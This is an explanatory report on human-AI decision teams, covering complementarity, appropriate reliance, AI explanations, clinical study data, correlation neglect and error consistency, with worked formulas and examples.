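# Human-AI Teams: Does Understanding the AI Help When People and Machines Make Different Errors?

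## What human-AI teams, intelligibility and AI-specific errors are

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on the same case, usually with the AI giving advice and the person making the decision. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside an AI's diagnosis, or a loan officer may look at an AI's credit assessment. The team can in principle be more accurate than either member alone, because each may be right on some cases that the other gets wrong. To achieve this, the person has to know when to follow the AI and when to override it. Many researchers have hoped that having the AI explain its advice would make this easier.

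A case from an emergency room in Henderson, Nevada, shows what the decision looks like. Adam Hart, a nurse, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), the charge nurse told him to follow protocol and start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. (The account in Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* differs on this point and has the patient receiving a slow infusion of fluids. The hospital declined to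 discuss the case.)

The flag may have been correct, since Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis. The danger came from the treatment that the protocol called for after the flag. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine that AI models should function like well-trained team members: "If this new member is unintelligible, people aren't gonna use it." Her point is about whether clinicians will use the tool, which is a separate question from whether understanding it leads them to better decisions.

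### Teams and complementarity

People took advice from software long before machine learning. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the science writer Bennie Mols that AI is different because it is right only some of the time, often makes unpredictable mistakes, can behave differently in contexts that look alike to the user, and can change over time. He illustrated the last point with a hypothetical car autopilot that is 100% accurate on highways and 70% accurate on winding roads until an update brings both to 95%. Drivers already supervise it on winding roads, but they have stopped watching on highways, so the update leads to accidents there. The AI's average accuracy therefore does not determine how well the team performs.

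Complementarity is the case in which the team is more accurate than the person alone and also more accurate than the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by means of a loss L, a measure of error over a set of cases:

L(team) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }

This is a yes-or-no property, and a team that only matches its better member does not have it. The definition also allows the team to reach an answer that neither partner proposed at first.

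Augmentation is a weaker standard than complementarity because the team has to beat only the person alone, not the AI. If a doctor who is right on 70% of scans reaches 80% with help from an AI that is right on 85%, the AI has augmented her, but it would have been more accurate by itself. Studies that compare assisted people only with unassisted people can show augmentation but not complementarity. Complementarity depends on how the person's and the AI's errors overlap, and on what the person does when the two disagree.

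### Reliance and trust

A person shows appropriate reliance when she follows the AI's advice where it is correct and overrides it where it is incorrect. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this a common definition in a field that has not settled on one. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

Researchers disagree about how to count these. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two approaches in equal use, with ten studies each. The traditional approach compares the AI's advice with the person's final answer. The alternative comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who also take into account what the person answered before seeing the advice. With a right or wrong answer at each stage there are eight possible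 outcomes:

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional count | Count by Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | left out |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
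| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | left out |

In the first row, a physician who independently reaches the same wrong diagnosis as the AI counts as over-reliant under the traditional method, although the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. But their method requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, and many systems in use do not work that way. Hart's alert, for example, came up while he was still listening to the ambulance report.

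Reliance is behaviour that an experimenter can observe directly, whereas trust is an attitude, which experimenters usually measure with a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues use a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help one achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. People may rely on advice without trusting its source. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option, and the charge nurse in Henderson had a protocol to follow and did not need to trust the AI. People may also trust an adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out that over-reliance can stem from simple error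 or a wish to avoid responsibility, as well as from too much trust.

A rise in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is useful. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, without showing that they can tell its good advice from its bad.

### Intelligibility

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) defines a model as intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to a feature (a property of the input, such as a patient's age) will change the output. Weld and Bansal prefer this "what if" test to simulation, a test other researchers had suggested. A model passes the simulation test if a person can easily predict its output for a given input, as with a short formula that the reader can work through. Weld and Bansal add that the user should be able to reliably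 modify how the output responds to a change in a feature. This requirement matters more to whoever maintains the model than to someone receiving its advice.

The "what if" test is the less demanding of the two. Anyone who can simulate a model can simulate it with and without a change and compare the results, but a person can sometimes predict the effect of a change without being able to simulate the whole model. Weld and Bansal's example is a simple classifier that judges whether a passage is positive or negative by adding up a weight for each word. Nobody would add thousands of weights in their head, but a reader can look up one word's weight and see which way the result would move without that word. They prefer this test for a reason from the philosophy of causation, where explaining an event means giving information about its causes, and the usual way to identify a cause is to imagine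 the situation without it.

They also stress that an explanation answers a contrastive question, "why this and not that?" If an AI labels a photograph "indigo bunting", the colour blue explains why it did not say "chickadee", but explaining why it did not say "denim pants" requires pointing to the wings and beak. For a person with her own opinion, the relevant contrast is presumably between the AI's answer and hers, and an explanation prepared in advance may address a different one.

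A developer can make a system intelligible in two ways. One is to choose a model that people can read as it stands, such as a sum of a few well-understood terms. The other is to keep an opaque model, typically a large neural network, and add an explanation. LIME, a widely known method of the second kind, generates many slightly altered versions of the case at hand and records the opaque model's output on each. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. The user sees the simple model, which is at best accurate for cases close to the original.

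Both approaches have drawbacks. Weld and Bansal report that readable models perform competitively when there are a moderate number of meaningful features, but clearly worse on text, images and audio, which have millions of features. An added explanation works with any model, but it necessarily differs from what the model does, because a complete trace of a large network would be far too complex to follow and every simplification makes it less faithful.

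### The pneumonia model

Weld and Bansal show what a readable model can do with an example from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives 0.5.)

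But a less accurate system in the same project, which learned readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed that treatment. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and they used logistic regression instead. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks, but they didn't know what other misleading patterns the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective.

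Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a model of this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (death or survival), g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the terms add up, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, so a doctor could inspect all of it as 56 pictures. It was also the most accurate of the models compared, though the differences were small: its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests (an opaque method) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The picture for asthma sloped downwards, meaning that asthma lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete that term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

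Testing would not have caught the problem, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. For them, a low risk with asthma was the correct prediction. Caruana (2022) observes in his slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that a model scores better on the test set if it learns this pattern. He adds that the unrepaired model would work well for a health insurer but becomes dangerous when someone uses it to choose treatments.

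The asthma example is limited as evidence about teams because the people who recognised the error were researchers examining a whole model before anyone relied on it, not clinicians with one patient and one recommendation. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues could only suspect the same cause as in the asthma error and recommend further investigation. They could find suspicious patterns by reading the model, but they needed medical knowledge to judge them.

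### AI-specific errors

The asthma rule contradicts what any physician knows, so it is a good example of an AI-specific error, a mistake that an AI makes and a person would not. Weld and Bansal illustrate this with two overlapping shapes, one for the mistakes that people can make and a smaller one for the AI's mistakes. The AI-specific errors are in the part of the smaller shape that lies outside the larger one. A stranger example of theirs is an image recogniser that correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon after a change too small for people to see.

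The diagram separates how many errors are made from which cases they occur on. Suppose a person errs on 100 cases in a thousand and an AI errs on 60, and they share 40 of those errors. Replacing the person with the AI would reduce total errors by 40 but introduce 20 that the person would not have made. Weld and Bansal were thinking about legal liability, because a self-driving car could reduce accidents overall and still cause some that no human driver would have caused. These AI-specific errors are more promising for a team, since the human partner is equipped to catch them.

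The diagram sorts mistakes by kind, but experimenters count individual cases. On a particular scan, the person may be right and the AI wrong because of a slip that a tired radiologist could equally have made. The team gains as much from correcting that slip as from correcting an AI-specific error, though one may be easier for the person to spot than the other. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which do not.

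### Kinds of explanation

In this literature, an explanation is anything a system presents, beyond the answer and its confidence score, to convey why the AI gave that answer. Some explanations use highlighted features, which mark the parts of the input that mattered most. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a fact-checking system that highlights the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA" in a claim and its evidence. Other explanations use similar examples, which are earlier cases that resemble the present one or that most influenced the model in training. Weld and Bansal imagine a user who worries that a fish classifier is responding to the background and asks to see the training images behind its answer.

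Other explanations give arguments for and against each possible answer. Warren and colleagues describe a version called evaluative AI, in which the system presents the evidence on both sides without making a recommendation. A prose rationale is a justification in ordinary sentences. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a language model produces before its final answer.

Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and useful if it helps people achieve their goal. A fluent explanation can be highly plausible and still misdescribe the model. Raees and Papangelis add that a correct answer can come with an incorrect explanation, and vice versa.

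### The baseline and the argument

Many AI systems can already give a confidence score, which is a stated probability that an answer is right. If the score is calibrated, so that the AI is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80%, a person can use it to decide when to be suspicious. The score takes a second to read and requires no understanding of the model. An explanation takes longer to read, so it is worth adding only if it helps more than the score does. An experiment that compares advice plus explanation with no advice cannot test this, because the advice or the score might account for the whole improvement. Warren and colleagues made the necessary comparison by giving their control group a text that only restated the AI's verdict and its certainty.

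Explanations could be more useful than the score, because an AI can be confident and wrong. The unrepaired pneumonia model would tend to predict a lower risk of death for a patient with asthma, and users couldn't tell why from the number alone. A display that listed asthma as a reason for the low risk would at least show the mistake to someone able to recognise it.

That is the hope behind explanations in general. Fok and Weld describe the expectation that they would make the AI's decision process interpretable and thereby support appropriate reliance. As an argument it has three premises:

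1. The person and the AI err on different cases.
2. The explanation looks different when the AI is wrong.
3. The person notices the difference and acts on it.

If premise 1 is true, the AI makes mistakes that the person could correct. One reason to expect this in medicine is that clinicians and models have different information. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, while clinicians also see how patients walk and how they answer questions.

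Premise 2 is about the explanation. A rationale that reads equally well for right and wrong answers doesn't help the person tell them apart.

Premise 3 requires the person to have enough knowledge to see that asthma is an odd reason to expect a patient to do well, enough time to look, and enough authority to act on what she sees. Hart knew what a dialysis catheter meant and refused the order, but it still took a physician to change the treatment.

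## Theory: when different errors let a team beat its better member

Simple arithmetic shows how much a team can gain when the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases, and how much of that gain depends on what the person does when the two disagree.

### Four groups of cases

Before the person sees any advice, each case belongs to one of four groups. The percentages below come from an experiment on safety judgments, described later with the other experiments on prose explanations.

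| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | both right, B = 49.8% | only the person right, Ω = 12.7% |
| **Person wrong** | only the AI right, R = 15.5% | both wrong, 22.0% |

The person alone is right in B + Ω = 62.5% of cases, and the AI alone in B + R = 65.3%. An ideal chooser, who always picks the right answer when either partner has it, would reach an oracle accuracy of B + Ω + R = 78.0%.

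Now assume that the team keeps any answer on which the partners agree and otherwise picks one of their two answers. Cases that both get right stay right, cases that both get wrong stay wrong, and only the disagreements matter. Let s, the correction rate, be the fraction of the Ω cases that the team gets right, and let t, the adoption rate, be the fraction of the R cases that it gets right. Then

team accuracy = B + sΩ + tR

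The AI alone scores B + R, so the team beats it when sΩ > (1 − t)R. That is, the person must gain more cases by overriding wrong advice than she loses by overriding right advice. The team beats the person alone when tR > (1 − s)Ω. Both inequalities are derived here from the two assumptions, and they match a published theorem discussed below.

Suppose s = 0.5 and t = 0.8, so the person keeps half of her right answers when the AI contradicts them and accepts four fifths of the right advice that contradicts her. The team then scores 49.8 + 6.35 + 12.4, or about 68.6%, which is complementarity but still more than nine points below the oracle.

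Both rates can be calculated from Schemmer and colleagues' table of outcomes in the previous section. The adoption rate t, which they call relative AI reliance, is correct AI reliance divided by the sum of correct AI reliance and incorrect self-reliance. The correction rate s, which they call relative self-reliance, is the corresponding fraction for cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. An experimenter who doesn't record first answers can measure the team's accuracy but cannot split it into s and t for individual decisions.

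### Persuasion and discrimination

An explanation could simply make the AI more convincing. Suppose it makes people accept more advice of every kind, so that acceptance of right advice and of wrong advice both rise by δ. Then t goes up by δ, s goes down by δ, and the team's accuracy changes by

δR − δΩ = δ(R − Ω)

R − Ω is also the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's, because B cancels. So a merely persuasive explanation helps exactly when the AI is the more accurate partner, and it does so without anyone understanding anything. (This result, too, is worked out here.)

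| | s | t | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 | 0 | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 0 | 1 | 65.3% |
| Team, advice without explanation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 68.6% |
| Team, merely persuasive explanation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 68.8% |
| Team, explanation that separates right from wrong advice | 0.6 | 0.9 | 71.4% |
| Oracle | 1 | 1 | 78.0% |

The persuasive explanation adds only 0.3 points because the partners are close in accuracy. If the AI were 20 points better than the person, the same shift of 0.1 would add two points, and an experimenter might mistake this for evidence that the explanation had taught people when to trust the AI. If the person were the better partner, the same explanation would lower the team's accuracy.

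Discrimination, or how well people tell right advice from wrong, is s + t − 1. This equals the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice, counted over disagreements, and persuasion doesn't change it. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement has s = t = 0.5, so her discrimination is zero and the team scores 63.9%, halfway between the partners. In the table, discrimination is 0.3 without an explanation, 0.3 with the persuasive explanation and 0.5 with the explanation that helps people separate right from wrong advice. Real explanations needn't shift both rates equally, so it is safer to report s and t than accuracy alone.

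### How large an accuracy gap a team can bear

People often assume that a much better AI has nothing to gain from a human partner. Substituting R = Ω + gap, where the gap is the AI's lead in accuracy, turns the condition for beating the AI into

(s + t − 1)Ω > (1 − t) × gap

The more the partners' errors overlap, the closer in accuracy they have to be for the team to beat the AI. With s = 0.5, t = 0.8 and Ω = 12.7%, the team would beat the AI as long as the AI's lead was below about 19 points. If the errors overlapped so much that the person was right and the AI wrong on only 2% of cases, the lead would have to be below 3 points.

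Steyvers and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*, reached a similar conclusion using a statistical model that combines the answers and confidence ratings of people and image classifiers. They showed that the combination can succeed even when the partners differ in accuracy, provided that the difference stays within a bound set by the correlation between the partners' confidence scores. As Byun and Wilder (2026) point out in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Steyvers and colleagues compared these combinations with teams of several humans or several models. The theoretical analysis in the 2022 paper also takes the model's parameters as known. Because a formula combined the answers, the result concerns the information available in them, and a person deciding without the formula may use less of that information.

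Besides making different errors, the person and the AI must each be better on some recognisable type of case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a result by Donahue and colleagues (2022), who divided cases into types and assumed that the team's error rate on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. Under that assumption, the team cannot beat its better member if each partner's error rate is the same on every type, or if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type. An explanation might help the person recognise the type of case on which she is better.

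### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that under the four-group table's assumption that the team keeps agreed answers, complementarity holds exactly when two conditions are both met. "Human correction" means that when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is more likely wrong than right (sΩ > (1 − t)R). "Algorithmic correction" means that when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is more likely wrong than right (tR > (1 − s)Ω). If the AI is the more accurate partner, human correction is enough, because algorithmic correction then follows.

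They also express appropriate reliance as two conditions that amount to s > ½ and t > ½, and show that it is not equivalent to complementarity. For example, if Ω is 5%, R is 20%, and both rates are 0.6, the person handles most disagreements well. But she corrects the AI's errors in 3% of cases and rejects its correct answers in 8%, so the AI would do better without her.

Campagner and colleagues then took data from seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and gave a final one. The paper reports how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred, and s and t in this table follow from those counts:

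| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| ECG | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.64 | 0.77 |
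| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The team beat the doctors in all seven studies but beat the AI in just the last three, the only ones in which the doctors were more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a much more accurate AI can keep the team from beating its better member by making people less likely to correct the AI. They worry that users come to rely on the AI too much.

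Their counts fit that explanation poorly. In the four studies where the team did worse than the AI, doctors kept between 85% and 91% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, so they were intervening often. They mostly went wrong by rejecting correct advice. In the MRI study, radiologists rightly overrode the AI 202 times and wrongly overrode it 238 times. In the study of inflammatory lesions, doctors accepted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them. If they had accepted 39%, the team would have done slightly better than the AI.

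The idea of a trap is still partly true, because a larger AI lead makes the test harder to pass. In the ECG study, cases where only the AI was right were about twice as common as cases where only the doctor was right. Even doctors who never gave up a right answer would have had to accept the AI's advice in more than half of the cases where only the AI was right to beat it. A person working with a strong AI has to be selective about overriding it, and these doctors weren't.

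It is unclear how far this generalises. Campagner and colleagues do not present the seven studies as a controlled test, and making doctors commit to an answer first may have made them more stubborn. The five studies that used a simulated AI had the five lowest adoption rates. In the two that used a real one, on X-rays and colorectal lesions, doctors accepted at least 77% of the correct advice. With so few studies, this gap could easily be due to other differences between them.

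The counts also test the assumption about agreed answers. In the X-ray study, doctors changed 16 of the 177 answers on which they and the AI were both right, and corrected 10 of the 14 on which both were wrong. The full theorem allows for such changes. If doctors spoil more agreed answers than they correct, they have to make up the difference on the disagreements, and in the X-ray study they easily did.

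### When nobody knows who is right where

Settling disagreements by going with whichever partner is more certain can make a team less accurate than either partner alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves a more general result for yes-or-no questions on which each partner gives a calibrated probability. Unless a fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into an answer practically always defers to the same partner, it will do worse than the less accurate partner in some situations.

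Even when both partners are calibrated, their probabilities alone do not show which of them is right when they disagree. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a fracture at 80% and the doctor puts it at 40%. A team might follow the AI because 80% is further from even odds. But calibration only requires that 80% of all the cases the AI rates at 80% are fractures. The cases among these that the doctor rates at 40% could be exactly the ones where the AI is wrong, if they are rare enough. Following the doctor could fail in the same way.

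A team can avoid the theorem's limit in two ways. It can learn from past cases who tends to be right in which kind of disagreement, or the person can use information about the case that neither probability captures. Campagner and colleagues rely on the second, since their model allows the way a team settles a disagreement to depend on the situation. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg also identify one form of collaboration with a guarantee, in which one partner catches the other's obvious errors. A physician who sees a model treat asthma as protective is in roughly that position.

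Byun and Wilder study a person who knows how her own judgments relate to the truth but is unsure how good the AI is. Their example is a scientist who can easily ask a language model to forecast hundreds of experiments but can run only a few of them. She can therefore see how often the model agrees with her but has little evidence of how often it is right.

In the basic model, the person's estimate and the AI's estimate are each the truth plus normally distributed noise, up to scaling. If the person knew the whole joint distribution, she could benefit from any information in the AI's estimate that her own did not already contain. Without that knowledge, she looks for a rule that does at least as well as ignoring the AI for every level of AI quality she considers possible, and better for some. Such a rule exists if the AI's estimate has at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and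 the two partners' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The rule subtracts from the AI's estimate the part she could have predicted from her own, then moves her estimate a little in the direction of the remainder.

If the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of a benefit only when

γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between the partners' errors, and δ (unrelated to the δ above) is the smallest she considers possible between the AI's estimate and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in her own estimates φ_H that is noise, given the true value θ. If half of the variation is noise, γ must be below half of δ, and if only a tenth is, γ must be below a tenth of δ. The better her own judgment is, the less correlated the errors must be for the guarantee to hold, so it mainly covers people whose judgment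 is weak. Byun and Wilder describe this as a movement towards automation.

Byun and Wilder then compared forecasts by people and by language models on real benchmarks covering future events and social science, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation meaningfully but did not consistently remove it, and they suggest training models to supply complementary information instead. Their "robust complementarity" compares the team only with the person alone, which this report calls augmentation. Their condition also concerns what can be guaranteed, so a team that fails it may still do well in practice.

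### Choosing between answers and combining evidence

Ferrario recently proved that a team cannot achieve complementarity if, on every case, it adopts either the person's answer or the AI's, however often it picks the right one. This appears to rule out everything in the worked example. It also appears to rule out complementarity in most advice-taking, which works the same way.

It depends on an unusual definition. The usual one, given earlier, compares average losses over all cases. Ferrario first takes the smaller loss on each case and then averages:

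- usual benchmark: min{ average loss of person, average loss of AI }
- case-by-case benchmark: average of min{ loss of person, loss of AI }

If the team always gives either the human's answer or the AI's, its loss on a case can't be less than the smaller of their two losses, so its average loss can't be less than the average of those smaller losses. With right-or-wrong answers, this case-by-case benchmark is the oracle, which scores 78.0% in the worked example. The team with the helpful explanation scores 71.4%, well above the AI's 65.3%, but it fails under Ferrario's definition because it does not exceed 78.0%. Even a perfect chooser would fail, because it would only match the oracle's score.

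Ferrario calls both benchmarks legitimate but prefers the stricter one in medicine and other high-stakes work, because an average can hide poor use of the available answers. In an example he constructs, the team's average loss is 1 and the better partner's is 2, even though in every case one partner or the other had an answer with no loss. The stricter benchmark is therefore useful for improving a team. But a hospital deciding whether to use a team has only the person or the AI as alternatives. It can't deploy the oracle, which would have to know the right answers already.

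Ferrario's other results are more informative about what a team could do beyond choosing one partner's answer. When the answer is a number, compromise can beat both partners. If a house is worth $300,000, and the estate agent says $280,000 and the AI $320,000, their average is exactly right. Compromise does not have this effect with probabilities. If a patient has a fracture, and the doctor gives it a probability of 60% and the AI 80%, anything in between is worse than the AI's 80%. To do better than both, the team has to go above 80%.

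A team should sometimes be more confident than either of its members. If a hypothesis starts at even odds and two independent pieces of evidence would each raise its probability to 80%, together they raise it to about 94%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease is very rare, and treatment requires a high probability that the patient has it. The AI has evidence from laboratory results and past records, and the clinician has evidence from the bedside. Neither has enough evidence to justify treatment, but together they do.

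In that example both partners would answer "don't treat", and a team that kept every agreed answer would be wrong. Both partners are wrong in 22% of cases in the worked example, and the team can correct some of these if the partners exchange evidence as well as verdicts. An explanation could help here by telling the doctor something she did not know, a benefit that s and t do not capture. But going beyond 80% is right only if the two pieces of evidence are separate.

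### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rely partly on the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist weighs three findings. Two each count one point towards a fracture, and the third counts three points against. She correctly concludes, by three points to two, that there is no fracture. The AI detects only the first two findings and reports a fracture. If she adds its two points to her tally, she counts those findings twice and wrongly concludes, by four points to three, that there is a fracture.

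Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, build a model of this. They call each piece of evidence a cue, and measure the overlap λ as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. They describe the person by her awareness of the overlap and by her trust β, the factor by which she scales the AI's evidence, with β = 1 meaning no discount. A person with full awareness and β = 1 never does worse than either source alone. Someone with no awareness of the overlap is right with probability

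Φ[ (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)) ]

where τ_H and τ_A measure the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. The last term under the root, which contains λ, is the penalty for overlap. The person alone scores Φ[√(τ_H/2)].

From this Kong and colleagues map out when the team, the person alone or the AI alone is most accurate. Amin and colleagues, largely the same group, had described the pattern in an earlier version of the model:

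- With low overlap, even a person who ignores it benefits from the AI, until the AI becomes so good that it does better alone.
- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, a stronger one makes the team best, and a very strong one does better alone.
- With high overlap, the team is never the best option, and the choice passes directly from the person to the AI as the AI improves.

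A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with the person. If it gains cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected share of its cues that the person already has stays the same. To reduce that share, developers would have to train the AI on what the person tends to miss.

A person who neglects overlap gives the weaker partner too much influence. When that partner is the AI, distrusting it partly cancels the mistake, so teaching her to trust it fully could make her decisions worse. In the model, a very weak AI does harm only if λ exceeds 1 − β/2, a threshold that is one half at full trust and higher at lower trust.

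News coverage of this work may exaggerate the danger. Zewe (2026) begins MIT's 30 November announcement, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, with the point that assistance can hurt people who don't realise the AI is giving them information they already have. According to the longer text that WebWire reposted under the same title, a team with strong neglect and high overlap does worse than either partner would alone. That cannot happen in the model, because adding two informative signals with positive weights never gives a result less reliable than the weaker signal. Any loss relative to the person working alone is also small unless she over-trusts the AI. With β = 1, the maximum loss calculated here from the formula above is about 1.4 percentage points.

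Zewe describes a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. This differs from the problem in the tally because both partners are already wrong, so double counting makes her more confident without changing her answer. It lowers accuracy only if she would otherwise have kept looking, a possibility the model leaves out.

Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285), and GPT-4o would have done better alone. In simulations, the right level of trust added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. When trust is this low, a weak AI would do harm only if the person already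 had more than 86% of its evidence. The overlap in this dataset was fairly small, so Kong and colleagues could estimate trust precisely but learned little about whether people notice overlap. ChatBench is therefore evidence of under-trust, but it does not confirm the model's result that correlation neglect does harm.

### What theory cannot supply

These results do not predict s or t for a particular team. In the seven clinical studies, s ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 and t from 0.16 to 0.81, too widely to assume a typical value. A team also cannot compute its own rates while it works, because that requires knowing the right answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* argues that researchers can likewise establish complementarity only afterwards, and that it may not hold once the AI is updated or people change how they use it.

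An explanation might raise both rates, raise one and lower the other, or change neither, and the team's accuracy alone may not be enough to tell which. Experimenters have to measure these effects with real people. B, Ω and R are easier to obtain, because the person and the AI only have to answer the same questions separately.

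## Measurements: how human errors and AI errors differ

When people and AI systems answer the same items separately, researchers can compare which ones each gets wrong. The comparison shows how much they could gain by working as a team. But because nobody sees anyone else's answer, it doesn't show whether people would recognise when they are right and the AI is wrong.

### Error consistency

Two deciders who are each right 95% of the time will agree on most items even if they have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

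κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two deciders agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Expected agreement is how often they would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. κ is 1 if they err on exactly the same items, 0 if their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less.

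In the safety-judgment example from the theory section, observed agreement is 49.8% + 22.0% = 71.8%. The partners' accuracies of 62.5% and 65.3% give an expected agreement of 0.625 × 0.653 + 0.375 × 0.347, or about 53.8%. So κ = (0.718 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538), or about 0.39.

With a little algebra, κ also gives the share of cases on which the person could correct the AI. The disagreements Ω + R equal (1 − κ)(1 − expected agreement), and R exceeds Ω by the AI's lead in accuracy. Hence

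Ω = ½ [(1 − κ)(1 − expected agreement) − AI's lead]

Keeping the two accuracies fixed and changing only κ shows how much the overlap matters:

| κ | Only the person right (Ω) | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 87.0% |
| 0.39 | 12.7% | 78.0% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 3.2% | 68.5% |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ for two equally accurate deciders as the share of items on which one would have to copy the other's result if it answered independently on the rest. They also describe two problems with the measure.

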